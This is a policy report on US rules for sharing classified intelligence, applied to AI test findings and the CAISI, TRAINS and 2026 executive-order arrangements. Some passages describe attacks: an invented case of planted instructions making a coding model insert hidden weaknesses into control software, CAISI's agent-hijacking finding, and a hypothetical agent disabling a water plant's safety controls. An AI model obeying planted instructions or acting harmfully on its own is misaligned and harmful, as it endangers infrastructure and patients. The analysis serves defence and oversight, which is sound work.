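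ODNI's *Classification Management and Control Markings System* (2013), or ICD 710, covers markings. The general classification order already requires officials to choose the lower level when in doubt. ICD 710 adds that they must apply the least restrictive appropriate controls on distribution, a decision separate from the classification level. A Secret report might be open to every cleared reader with a need to know, or it might carry a further marking that limits it to named agencies.

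Authors must also, as far as possible, keep information that needs no distribution control out of paragraphs that need one. The pattern in the damaged code should therefore have its own paragraph, since a sentence about the intercepted channel could restrict the whole paragraph it appears in. Recipients who believe a marking is wrong are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it. ODNI's archived list of directives still included ICDs 208, 209 and 710 in July 2026.

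### Reports that need the author's permission

The marking ORCON, short for "originator controlled", means that recipients need the author agency's permission to pass a report beyond its approved readers. ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls*, or ICPG 710.1, of July 2012, limits the marking to classified intelligence that meets at least one of six criteria:

- it reveals a source, method or activity that an adversary could counter, and other controls are not enough to protect it;
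- it assesses counterintelligence risks or vulnerabilities and may need limited distribution;
- it assesses cybersecurity risks or vulnerabilities and may need limited distribution;
- officials are using it for investigative, operational or legal action;
- an agreement with another agency or government requires the marking;
- a leak could prompt a foreign government or group to start counterintelligence work.

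The cybersecurity criterion could cover many AI findings, such as an intelligence agency's classified assessment of how easily attackers can manipulate a coding model. Agencies must still decide case by case whether to use ORCON, and they may not use it when another marking would protect the information adequately.

A recipient can share an ORCON report within its own intelligence agency without asking the agency that wrote it. It can also share the report with the headquarters that controls it, with officials who directly support the head of its department, and with department offices that act on its behalf and their immediate intelligence customers. All these readers must still have the right clearance and a need to know. The Energy Department's intelligence office could therefore show an ORCON report from the NSA to the Energy Secretary's close staff, but it would need the NSA's permission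 to show the report to CAISI, which is in a different department.

The author can avoid repeated requests by approving readers or uses in advance and listing them at the top of the report. For example, the NSA could pre-approve all cleared CAISI testers. ODNI asks authors to discuss likely readers with recipients beforehand, including the offices that serve congressional oversight committees. Senior ODNI officials can also set up secure online workspaces on particular subjects, where members may post relevant ORCON reports from any participating agency. AI models would be a suitable subject for one.

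Without pre-approval, the recipient must explain why the new reader needs the report. The author agency then has three days to decide on the request or explain why it needs longer, generally no more than seven days. If a request requires immediate action, the agency answers within 24 hours. If someone must respond in less than eight hours to an imminent threat to life, or to defend the homeland, the emergency rule in the general classification order applies. The author agency must put any refusal in writing, and a recipient agency can ultimately appeal to the DNI.

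ORCON also limits what readers may do. Without the author's permission, they may not take investigative, operational or legal action based on the report. ICPG 710.1 does not define operational action, but removing suspect code from a nuclear laboratory's machines could well count. In that case, a reader would need permission before removing the code, even if the report identified exactly what was wrong.

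This is a good reason to attach a tearline. ICD 209 requires one for every ORCON report that contains threat information, except National Intelligence Estimates (the community's formal joint assessments), the President's daily brief, certain sensitive series, finished analysis based on all types of source, and periodic digests. The exception for finished analysis could matter a great deal for AI. A thorough assessment of a model might combine intercepts, test results and company reports, so the agency that wrote it would not have to attach a tearline unless someone asked for one.

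### One finding in three versions

Suppose that the software in the invented case controls pumps, ventilation and other equipment, and that hospitals and water utilities use similar products. The NSA's full report is Top Secret and marked ORCON. In shortened form, it reads:

> In February 2027 the NSA intercepted five messages on a channel that only six members of a foreign hacking group use. The messages contain the exact instruction the group hides in free software libraries. When the coding model reads one of these libraries, the instruction makes it add a hidden weakness to control software. The NSA judges with moderate confidence that the group has damaged products from at least two makers, which the messages do not name. Damaged code opens a second network connection after each restart. The NSA has not tested this pattern on real code.

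The tearline for cleared agencies is Secret and has no ORCON marking:

> A foreign hacking group hides instructions in free software libraries. When the coding model reads one of these libraries, the instructions make it add a hidden weakness to control software. The NSA judges with moderate confidence that the group has damaged products from at least two makers. The damaged code opens a second network connection after each restart. The NSA has not tested this pattern on real code.

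The tearline omits the messages, their date, the channel and the hackers' exact wording. It keeps the confidence level and the caveat that nobody has tested the pattern. Without that caveat, an engineer who searched for the pattern and found nothing might wrongly conclude that the software was safe.

Hospitals and utilities need an unclassified version, since most of their technicians have no clearance. Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), names rural hospitals and local utilities among the operators of critical infrastructure that should get help with cyber defence. Their notice might read:

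> Attackers are hiding instructions in free software libraries. These instructions make a widely used coding model add weaknesses to control software. US agencies judge with moderate confidence that at least two makers' products are affected. Ask your suppliers whether they have used this model, and whether a person has reviewed the code. Until they answer, block any internet connection that your control systems do not need. Report unexpected connections to CISA.

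The real notice would name the model but leave out the second connection. It would go to thousands of organisations, so the hackers would probably see it, and they could change their code within a day.

| Version | Who can read it | What they can do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | Approved readers with Top Secret clearance and access to the compartment | Judge the evidence, study the hackers' wording and look for further targets | Pass it outside the permitted circle, or act on it, without the NSA's permission |
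| Tearline | Staff with Secret clearance and a need to know, including at CISA and CAISI | Search their own systems for the pattern and brief cleared engineers | Check the NSA's evidence, reproduce the exact attack or tell uncleared suppliers about the pattern |
| Notice | Hospital and utility staff, and in practice their suppliers | Question suppliers, restrict connections and report anything odd | Identify damaged code directly, or judge how the agencies know |

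The missing wording would affect CAISI's testers most, because they would have to invent their own hidden instructions to find out which other models have the same flaw. A failed attempt would not show that a model was safe. If the NSA gave permission, a tester with the right clearance and compartment access could read the full report and try the real instruction.

The notice is the weakest version of the warning, but it may lead to better information. If it prompts a supplier to review its products and the supplier finds the second connection on its own, agencies will have an unclassified source for the pattern. They could then cite the supplier in a second notice and tell every hospital what to look for. The hackers would have less reason to suspect an intercept, because the supplier's discovery would explain how the pattern became known.

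ICD 209 directs agencies to write tearlines about domestic threats for whoever has legal authority to act on them, which can include organisations outside the federal government. It specifically directs the FBI and Homeland Security's intelligence office to send tearlines on certain threats to state, local and tribal police and emergency responders. It does not mention hospitals or utilities, and Aftergood points out that it does not explicitly extend to the public either.

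### When an agency must warn the victim

So far the agencies have largely chosen the readers themselves, but ODNI's *Duty to Warn* (ICD 191, July 2015) requires intelligence agencies to warn people in danger. The duty arises when an agency obtains credible and specific information that a person or group faces an imminent threat of kidnapping, serious bodily injury or intentional killing. The target can also be an institution, a business or a place. The agency must warn the intended victim, or whoever is responsible for protecting the victim, regardless of the victim's nationality.

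Agencies may waive the duty on several grounds, and the directive gives these examples:

- the victim already knows about the threat;
- the victim is at risk only because of taking part in an armed conflict;
- there are reasonable grounds to believe that the victim is a terrorist, an assassin, a drug trafficker or someone involved in violent crime;
- a warning would unduly endanger US personnel, sources, methods or operations, or those of a foreign partner that supplied the information;
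- there is no reasonable way to deliver a warning.

If none of these grounds for a waiver applies, officials who are in doubt must give the warning. One senior officer confirms that the information is specific enough for a useful warning, and a different officer should decide on any waiver. If the victim is in the United States, the agency must consult the FBI about how to deliver the warning, unless the threat is too imminent to allow it. The agency should include an unclassified tearline where possible, and may deliver the warning anonymously if that is the only way to protect its sources.

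FAS's *Intelligence Agencies Have a "Duty to Warn" Endangered Persons* (2015) describes a case in northern Iraq in 1995, when a CIA team had to tell an American missionary that Iran's Revolutionary Guards planned to kill him. The officers knocked on his door and said they were from the State Department.

FAS also observes that no statute or court ruling appears to require such warnings, so the agencies seem to have taken on the duty voluntarily. The directive gives victims no right they can enforce in court. Outsiders know little about how departments apply the exceptions. The Knight Institute obtained *DOS Wiki* (2018), a State Department guide to the duty, by suing for records about Jamal Khashoggi, the murdered Saudi journalist. The government withheld the parts of the guide that presumably explain when officials may waive a warning.

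ICD 191 does not mention AI, but its duty to warn applies as usual if a person uses a chatbot to plan a killing. A test showing that a model could help people make a pathogen would not trigger the duty, because the finding identifies neither an impending attack nor a victim. The weaknesses in the control software would probably not trigger it either. But if a sixth intercepted message said the group would shut off the ventilation in a particular hospital's operating theatres on Friday to kill patients, the NSA would have to warn the hospital or waive the duty. Its most likely ground for a waiver would be the small number of people on the intercepted channel.

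Hacking for money is harder to classify. A gang might disable the same hospital to extract a ransom, without wanting anyone to die. The directive defines serious bodily injury as an injury that risks death or causes serious, permanent harm, without mentioning intent. An officer could therefore read the duty as covering an attack that was likely to injure patients, though the directive refers to threats "directed at" a victim, which suggests a narrower reading. *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks* (2015), published on the national security blog emptywheel soon after the directive appeared, claims that the NSA had secretly defined "serious bodily harm" to include threats to property. That claim concerns the NSA's use of a similar phrase, and ICD 191's definition covers only injuries.

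ICD 191 would be harder still to apply to an AI agent acting on its own. If an agent was about to disable a water plant's safety controls while pursuing some unrelated goal, no person would intend the harm, and the directive defines intentional killing as "deliberate". The case for a duty to warn is stronger under the injury provision, and the instruction to resolve doubts in favour of warning also supports it. An intelligence agency would have good grounds to warn the plant, but it could still argue that the directive did not require it to. CAISI and CISA would have no duty under the directive because they are outside the intelligence community.

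### Sharing with foreign governments

Hospitals abroad may use the same control software. ODNI's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* (ICD 403, March 2013) governs what US intelligence agencies can tell those hospitals' governments. Disclosure means showing foreign officials the information without leaving a copy, while release means giving them a copy to keep. Withholding a copy would do little to protect a short prompt, because an official could memorise it.

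Sharing must serve US foreign policy and security aims and bring the United States an identifiable benefit. An authorised official in the agency must also find that the recipient is likely to protect the information and unlikely to use it against US interests. In exceptional cases, the agency can share even if the recipient's protection is weak, provided the expected benefit outweighs the likely damage. The author agency generally has seven working days to answer a routine request. It must explain a refusal in writing and consider alternative wording. The DNI settles disputes that the agencies cannot resolve themselves.

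The companion guidance, ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* (ICPG 403.1), explains what adequate protection involves. The recipient must be able and willing to guard the information roughly as well as the United States does, and must not pass it on or use it for another purpose without approval from the agency that wrote it.

Agencies may not share unpublished intelligence about a US person unless the rules on such information allow it, so the NSA might have to remove details about the model's American developer. If British intelligence had supplied one of the messages, the NSA would need Britain's consent before giving it to Japan. The DNI must normally approve sharing anything that would identify a source or reveal intelligence about the recipient country, such as a finding that the hackers worked for its government.

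Both documents exclude Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons information. If tests showed that a model gave accurate help with weapons design, officials could share the restricted parts of the results with an ally only under a cooperation agreement that meets the Atomic Energy Act.

An author can also use the marking NOFORN to rule out foreign sharing. CBS News reported that the DNI's July 2025 order on the Russia-Ukraine talks used this marking. Even the closest US intelligence partners, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, could therefore receive only what was already public.

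ODNI's 2014 *Criteria and Conditions for Emergency Foreign Disclosure and Release* (ICPG 403.3) allows an agency head to override distribution markings in an emergency, when normal procedures would be too slow to meet an imminent threat. Such threats include an event expected within 24 hours that could endanger allied civilians or damage a friendly country's critical infrastructure. The agency must share as little as possible and should use a tearline if one exists. It must then tell the agency that produced the information within 24 hours, or as soon as the emergency allows, and no later than 30 days afterwards.

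## Have these rules improved sharing, and what did leaks change?

Investigators of the 11 September 2001 attacks concluded that US agencies had failed to pass on information that others needed. Agencies have since built many of the sharing systems those investigators asked for, but official auditors have mostly counted finished projects rather than measured how often secret reports reach the people who need them. In 2010, 2013 and 2023, people with wide access to classified networks copied and leaked files they did not need for their work, and the government responded mainly by tightening control of the networks.

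### What the CIA and FBI did not pass on

*Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, lists ten missed opportunities to disrupt the plot. In five of them, information about future hijackers Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi, or about an associate, did not reach the FBI staff who could have used it.

In late 1999 the NSA analysed communications linked to men it knew only as Khalid, Nawaf and Salem. It could have worked out Nawaf's full name, Nawaf al Hazmi, from earlier information in its own database. But the NSA saw its job as answering other agencies' requests, and no agency asked. In January 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al Mihdhar had a US visa, and in March that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The CIA did not tell the FBI or put either man on a watchlist.

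By June 2001, FBI agents in New York were investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of the USS Cole, an American warship. The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* describes a meeting at which an FBI analyst showed them surveillance photographs from a gathering in Malaysia that Mihdhar had attended. She had also found NSA reports about the gathering on Intelink, the intelligence agencies' internal network. She did not share them with the agents because the reports carried an instruction not to share them with criminal investigators without the Justice Department's permission. Her search did not turn up Mihdhar's visa because the CIA had not circulated its reports on tracking him.

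A CIA analyst at the same meeting knew about the visa and Hazmi's flight. Nobody asked him about them, and he didn't mention either. He later told investigators that he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. The FBI analyst said she had assumed he would speak up if he knew the answers. Mihdhar received a new visa two days after the meeting and flew to New York on 4 July.

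In late August, FBI analysts realised that Mihdhar was probably in the country. One of the Cole agents wanted to join the search, but an analyst believed that "the wall", the legal separation between intelligence and criminal work, excluded him and that he had to destroy his copy of the message about Mihdhar. The commission found that she had misunderstood the rules and that the NSA had already approved sharing its information with him. The FBI instead assigned the search to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and gave him 30 days to open a case.

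Officials also struggled to share general warnings. On 5 July the CIA briefed several domestic agencies on the al-Qaeda threat, and the attendees understood that they could not send advisories to their field offices. An immigration official asked for a summary she could pass on but never received one.

The commission did not claim that better sharing would have stopped the attacks. It doubted that watchlisting the two men would have been enough, since al-Qaeda had adapted when other operatives failed to enter the country. It thought detaining them in August 2001 could have derailed the plan, though investigators would have needed luck to find them in time.

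ODNI's later rules would have helped with some of these failures more than others:

| Failure | Later rule | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| The FBI analyst's search did not reveal Mihdhar's visa | ICD 501 makes collected information searchable across agencies | She would have seen at least a description, unless the CIA had hidden the report |
| The NSA waited for someone to ask about Nawaf | ICD 501 creates a duty to provide information and a duty to look for it | Another agency could have found his full name, but only by searching for it |
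| The CIA analyst stayed silent at the meeting | The same duty to provide | Uncertain, since he believed he had no authority to speak |
| The immigration official received no summary | ICD 209 sets deadlines for supplying tearlines | A quick answer if an intelligence agency had asked for her; her own agency was outside the community |
| The analyst misread the legal restrictions | ICPG 501.2 sends legal disputes to agency lawyers | A more reliable answer, but probably too late |

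The last of these shows how little the formal deadlines would have helped. A steward who took the full ten business days to answer a request made on 28 August 2001 would have replied on 12 September, the day after the attacks.

The 9/11 Commission criticised the need-to-know system for assuming that someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. It also pointed out that officials risked punishment for sharing too much but not for sharing too little. It proposed that authors separate facts from sources when they first write a report, and that agencies let one another search their databases, with a record of who looked at what. ODNI's directives included versions of both ideas. They did less about the penalties, although ICD 501 linked information sharing to staff appraisals.

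### False reports and missing corrections

In 2005 the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush had set up to examine US intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, found that false reports about Iraq had circulated widely but the doubts about them had not.

Most of the reports came from an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who claimed that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and would not give the United States direct access to him. The Defense HUMINT Service, which ran human sources for the Pentagon, distributed almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001. It did not try to establish whether he was truthful, because it regarded itself as a "conduit" and thought analysts should judge the contents.

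In May 2000 a Defense Department employee on assignment to the CIA met Curveball and developed several concerns about him. *Information Sharing*, another chapter of the commission's report, found that early reports questioning his credibility did not reach most analysts. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, and it relied mainly on Curveball for its claims about the mobile factories.

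Three other sources seemed to confirm Curveball's story. Defense HUMINT had warned in May 2002 that one of them was a fabricator, but it did not recall that source's report, and analysts began using it again in July. Secretary of State Colin Powell relied on the same sources when he spoke to the United Nations in February 2003. Nobody had told him about the fabricator or about the CIA's doubts over Curveball. The CIA did not recall Curveball's reports until May 2004, more than a year after the invasion.

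The commission did not consider poor sharing central to the failure over Iraq's weapons, so better sharing might not have prevented it. In findings reprinted by the website 911plus, the commission concluded that analysts had discounted early signs of trouble because they were too attached to a source who supported their assumptions. Admitting the error was also risky. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reported that CIA analysts lost their jobs after arguing that the agency should admit it had been duped.

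AI findings could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a government tester reports that a model has designed a working toxin, and five agencies repeat the claim in their own reports. If a laboratory later shows that the design fails, the correction has to reach the readers of all five agencies' reports. ODNI's rules on correcting tearlines and citing other agencies' reports now cover part of this problem.

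### What audits have measured

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, keeps a list of government activities it considers high-risk. GAO added the sharing of terrorism information to the list in 2005 because the government had serious difficulty analysing such information and getting it to agencies and companies, according to GAO's *Counterterrorism* (2023).

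Congress had already passed a law in 2004 requiring the President to create an "Information Sharing Environment", a framework of policies, standards and technology for exchanging terrorism information among federal agencies, states, local authorities and companies. In 2013 officials set 16 priority objectives for it. Agencies had completed 13 when GAO took the subject off its list in February 2017, but GAO's *Terrorism-Related Information Sharing* cautioned that the area still carried some risk and needed oversight.

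One unfinished objective was a common, automated way to find and retrieve information across federal systems. ICD 501 requires something similar within the intelligence community. A government-wide version could have helped agencies share AI findings, since CAISI and CISA are outside that community, but the framework mainly covers terrorism and related threats. The other two unfinished objectives were labelling data so that computers can find and protect it, and verifying users' identities across networks.

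GAO could not determine in 2023 how much of this work remained. The framework's programme manager, who checked agencies' progress and helped settle disputes over access, resigned in 2017 and had not been replaced. A 2020 law complicated the appointment. It barred the President from delegating the framework to the DNI but left the DNI responsible for naming its manager. GAO finished its audit in November 2022, but the report did not appear until June 2023 because ODNI spent months reviewing it for sensitive information.

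After requests from three Senate committees, the Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community, DHS and DOJ also examined sharing. Their *Review of Domestic Sharing of Counterterrorism Information* (2017) concluded that federal agencies and their local partners were committed to it. That is encouraging, but CIA and FBI officers often got on well in 2001 too. The 9/11 Commission described a CIA officer who did not tell an FBI colleague, also his friend, about an important identification, possibly because he did not see why it mattered.

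These reviews concern terrorism information, much of it shared with states and cities, so they offer little evidence of how ICD 501 works between intelligence agencies. The best evidence would be the Sensitive Review Boards' figures on disputes, but under ICPG 501.2 the boards report these to the Senior Review Group, not to the public.

Any improvement since 2001 would also be hard to attribute to ICD 501, which took effect only in 2009. By 2004 the government had removed the wall that confused the FBI's search for Mihdhar, and the WMD Commission counted more than 100 sharing initiatives between the attacks and its 2005 report.

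### How much is classified unnecessarily

The sharing rules matter less if officials classify too much, because each unnecessary marking keeps information from people without clearances. OODA Loop (2004) reported that Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, thought half of the classified documents he had reviewed did not need to be secret. Carol Haave, then a senior Pentagon security official, gave Congress a similar estimate the same year. Both had seen many secrets, but their figures were personal impressions, not audit results.

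President Obama signed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in October 2010. It required more training for people who classify information, and it required the inspectors general of agencies with classification authority to review their agencies' practices by September 2013 and again by September 2016. In the first review, the Justice Department's inspector general found no sign of widespread misclassification there, although officials persistently misunderstood parts of the process.

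This seems to contradict Kean, but the two were probably judging different things. An inspector general mainly checks whether a marking follows the rules, while Kean was asking whether the secret was worth keeping. If a classification guide requires officials to protect every test score for a certain kind of AI model, an official who marks a harmless score Secret has followed the rules. Better training would not fix that, but narrowing the guide would.

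The 2010 act did not end the complaints, as the Pentagon memo of October 2026 on incorrect classifications showed.

### What three leaks exposed

In 2010, Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military reports and more than 250,000 State Department cables. Her job gave her access to the military's Secret-level network. The State Department had made its cables available there to improve sharing after 2001, so an analyst assigned to Iraq could read messages from embassies all over the world. She could also copy files onto discs at her computer, and no alarm alerted anyone to how much she was taking.

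The Pentagon restricted copying to removable media, and the State Department disconnected its cable database from the military network. The copying restriction made theft harder without stopping anyone from reading a report. The disconnection also cut off users who had done nothing wrong, including any who needed the cables for their work.

President Obama's broader response was Executive Order 13587 of October 2011, which made each agency head responsible for protecting classified information on the agency's networks and for sharing it appropriately. Agencies had to appoint a senior official to oversee this work, set up a programme to detect insider threats (employees or contractors who might misuse their access) and assess their own compliance. The order also created a task force under the Attorney General and the DNI. The task force's minimum standards, which the President issued in November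 2012, required agencies to monitor what users do on classified networks.

The order set up a small office to work on sharing and security together, and placed it under the programme manager of the Information Sharing Environment. GAO found that post vacant in 2023, and ODNI had divided the manager's functions among its other offices.

Edward Snowden's leak showed that the new standards had not yet reached every site. Snowden was a contractor who had worked as a system administrator for the NSA in Hawaii, and in 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of the agency's documents. Administrators need broad access to keep computers running, even when they have no reason to read the files on them. In 2014 officials told The New York Times that he had used software to copy files automatically, and that the Hawaii site lacked the newer monitoring used elsewhere. After the leak the NSA began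 requiring two people for some sensitive administrative tasks, and its director announced plans to cut the number of system administrators by 90 percent.

The third leaker, Jack Teixeira, was a junior airman who maintained computer systems for an intelligence wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He had a Top Secret clearance and posted classified material on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. At first he retyped passages from documents, and later he photographed printed copies.

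Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman* quotes the Air Force inspector general's finding that some members of the airman's unit knew of as many as four instances of questionable behaviour. According to Task & Purpose, three people understood their duty to report him and deliberately did not. The inspector general found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was posting secrets, but they knew he was seeking out intelligence. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

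MeriTalk's *Air Force Details Data Access Reforms in Discord Leak Report* lists inconsistent definitions of "need to know" among the indirect causes of the leak. Some people in the unit evidently treated permission to use a classified system as permission to read anything on it. According to Defense One (2023), the Air Force's reforms are meant to ensure that staff have both a clearance and a need to know. President Obama's executive order on classification already required both, so the main failure was in applying an existing rule.

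These cases are strong evidence about access controls. Manning could retrieve far more than her assignment required, and Snowden and Teixeira had technical jobs that gave them access to files they had no need to read. Basing access on a person's current task, automatically checking for bulk copying, and having supervisors act on warnings would each have made at least one of the leaks harder.

The evidence against sharing itself is much weaker. None of the three leakers obtained their documents because a steward misjudged a colleague's request. If the NSA had sent the report on Mihdhar's gathering to the Cole agents in 2001, it would have reached a few investigators with an obvious reason to read it. That is very different from giving every user of a network access to a quarter of a million cables. A steward who cites Manning or Snowden when refusing a single request would therefore need to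 explain how their cases apply to that reader.

The precautions adopted after the Manning and Snowden leaks may protect AI findings less well than other secrets. Monitoring software can detect someone downloading 250,000 cables, but if an authorised reader memorised a one-sentence prompt, the logs would show only that they had opened a file in the ordinary way.

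## How do US agencies share AI test results today?

CAISI, the US government's main tester of AI models, is outside the intelligence community, so other agencies cannot search its reports under ICD 501 or appeal to the DNI when it withholds one. CAISI has shared results through voluntary agreements with developers and a taskforce of interested agencies. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a separate, classified process for judging models' hacking abilities, and officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. The administration finished a framework for the new process in August but did not publish it, so outsiders know little about how agencies share results.

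### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

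Developers give CAISI their models voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements, which gave NIST access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for any public account of the testing, and that some leading developers had not signed one.

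On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with three more companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements replaced earlier voluntary deals, which the parties had renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, CAISI would test the companies' models before deployment and in classified settings, and would study versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

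A model without safeguards answers questions that the public version would refuse, so testing it shows what a criminal could get by stealing the model or defeating its safeguards. If the public version refuses to help with a nerve agent and the unguarded version gives good instructions, testers know that only the safeguards keep the model from helping. The transcripts of these tests are more dangerous than those of ordinary tests because they can contain such instructions.

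An agreement to test a model in a classified setting lets testers ask questions whose correct answers are secret. For example, a weapons scientist could check the model's advice against secret designs. But a result that reveals the secret answer must carry the same classification, which makes it harder to share. Even the developer's engineers may need clearances to learn what is wrong with their model.

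CAISI had reportedly completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but that figure does not indicate how many of the results reached other agencies.

One exchange between CAISI and a developer is public. In September 2025 OpenAI and CAISI both described flaws that CAISI's testers had found in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser and use sites where its user has logged in. The testers found two conventional security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other defences blocked them. They combined these with agent hijacking, in which an agent follows instructions planted in the text it reads while working. The combined attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about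 them.

In this case CAISI told the one company that could fix the problem, and the public learned the conclusion after the method no longer worked. Both accounts come from organisations with an interest in showing that their partnership succeeds, but the accounts are specific about what the testers did. They are less detailed on sharing within government. An agency whose staff were using ChatGPT Agent that July would have wanted to know about the flaws before they were fixed, but it is unclear from either account whether CAISI warned any agencies.

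CAISI also published some of its assessments. One concluded that a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek performed poorly on accuracy, security and cost. Public reports are the easiest for agencies to share, because an official deciding whether to let staff use a Chinese model can read them without a clearance, a contact or a formal request.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI's main channel to other agencies has been the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced it in November 2024 with these founding members:

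- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office;
- the Energy Department, with ten national laboratories;
- Homeland Security, including CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health, the health department's research agency.

By May 2026, participants came from more than 10 agencies. Their subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. They jointly develop tests and assess national security risks, and they take part in red-teaming, which means attacking a system to expose its weaknesses.

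TRAINS brings together agencies that the intelligence directives separate, such as the NSA, which is an intelligence agency, and CISA and the National Institutes of Health, which are not. Working together also makes it easier to find out who needs a result. An Energy Department scientist who helps write a test on nuclear materials will probably hear how the models did, and she knows which colleagues should hear it too. Under ICD 501, she would have to search for a report that someone had already written, described and listed.

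The disadvantage is that an agency outside the taskforce may never learn that a finding exists. NIST's announcement does not mention a catalogue that other agencies can search, a deadline for answering their requests or a panel to hear appeals. It also does not specify what members may do with a developer's confidential information. Suppose a joint test showed that an unreleased model could help someone grow a dangerous virus. National Institutes of Health staff who took part would know this, but whether they could tell the Food and Drug Administration, which is in the same department, would depend on the result's classification and on CAISI's agreement with the developer.

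### The classified benchmark

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Commerce has a smaller role through NIST's director, who is one of several officials the three agencies consult.

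The NSA director makes the decision. In the Federal Register text, the director must consult:

- the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House;
- the President's science and technology assistant;
- the director of CISA;
- other Defense Department representatives, as appropriate.

NIST's director is not on this second list, so NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has a say in building the benchmark but no guaranteed say in applying it. The NSA director could still ask for CAISI's opinion, and would have good reason to, since CAISI has tested many of the models.

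The order is slightly unclear about what the NSA director decides. It tells the agencies to determine the threshold, and the next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the director. On a strict reading, the director decides only where the threshold falls. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the phrase as also covering which models cross the threshold, and criticises the order for giving one official both jobs. This broader reading is more practical because the order names nobody else to decide about individual models.

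The order's only provision on sharing the results is one sentence, which directs agencies to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order does not define "appropriate", set a deadline or give developers a way to challenge a refusal. As Hickok noted, a developer without security-cleared staff may not be able to read the result for its own model.

That provision does not mention other agencies. The order gives the Energy Department no right to see a model's score, though it does not forbid the NSA from sharing it, and officials may have thought such sharing too obvious to mention. An agency that took no part in building the benchmark would have to rely on goodwill or some other rule to get the score.

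The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model that was excellent at designing toxins but poor at hacking would not become a covered frontier model. Agencies still depend on CAISI's agreements, TRAINS and the Energy Department's work with developers for findings about biology.

### The 30 days before release

The order directs the same agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together. The partners are meant to include organisations that can use early access to protect critical infrastructure.

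Many accounts describe this as 30 days before public release. For example, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) refers to scrutiny of models "prior to public release". The Congressional Research Service uses the correct wording in one passage and the looser wording in another.

The difference can be months. Suppose a developer plans to release a model to a group of banks on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 May. Under the order's text, government access could start on 30 January, and agencies might find a serious problem before any bank received the model. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release instead, access would start on 1 April, a month after the banks received the model.

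After a test in the earlier window, the developer could retrain the model or change its safeguards in March and April, and the order does not provide for a second test. A finding from February might then describe a model that no longer exists. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a framework that allowed only a week would comply.

The order does not give public criteria for choosing trusted partners. A rural hospital that wanted early access could not tell from the text whether it qualified or where to apply.

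Government access is subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". These terms protect the developer's trade secrets, but their limits on use and disclosure can also prevent one agency from sharing a finding with another. If the terms allowed only the NSA and CISA to use the results, CISA could not simply send them to the Energy Department. The order does not require agreements to name other agencies from the start.

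Developers may also refuse to take part, since the order rules out any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service warns that this could leave gaps if major developers decline. But the government has other means of pressure: according to the same analysis, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

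### The clearinghouse for software flaws

The order's other new body, an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", deals with flaws in ordinary software. The Treasury Secretary had until 2 July 2026 to form it in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily.

AI models can now find software flaws faster than people can repair them, and several organisations may scan the same program at once. The clearinghouse is supposed to divide the scanning among them, search for flaws itself and check that reported flaws are real. It then coordinates repairs, decides which are most urgent and helps distribute patches.

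Suppose a bank and an AI company each use a model to examine a program that controls payment systems. The bank finds 300 possible flaws and the company finds 500. Many will be duplicates, and some will be false alarms. If the clearinghouse finds that only 12 are real and that attackers could easily use two of them, the program's maker knows to fix those two first.

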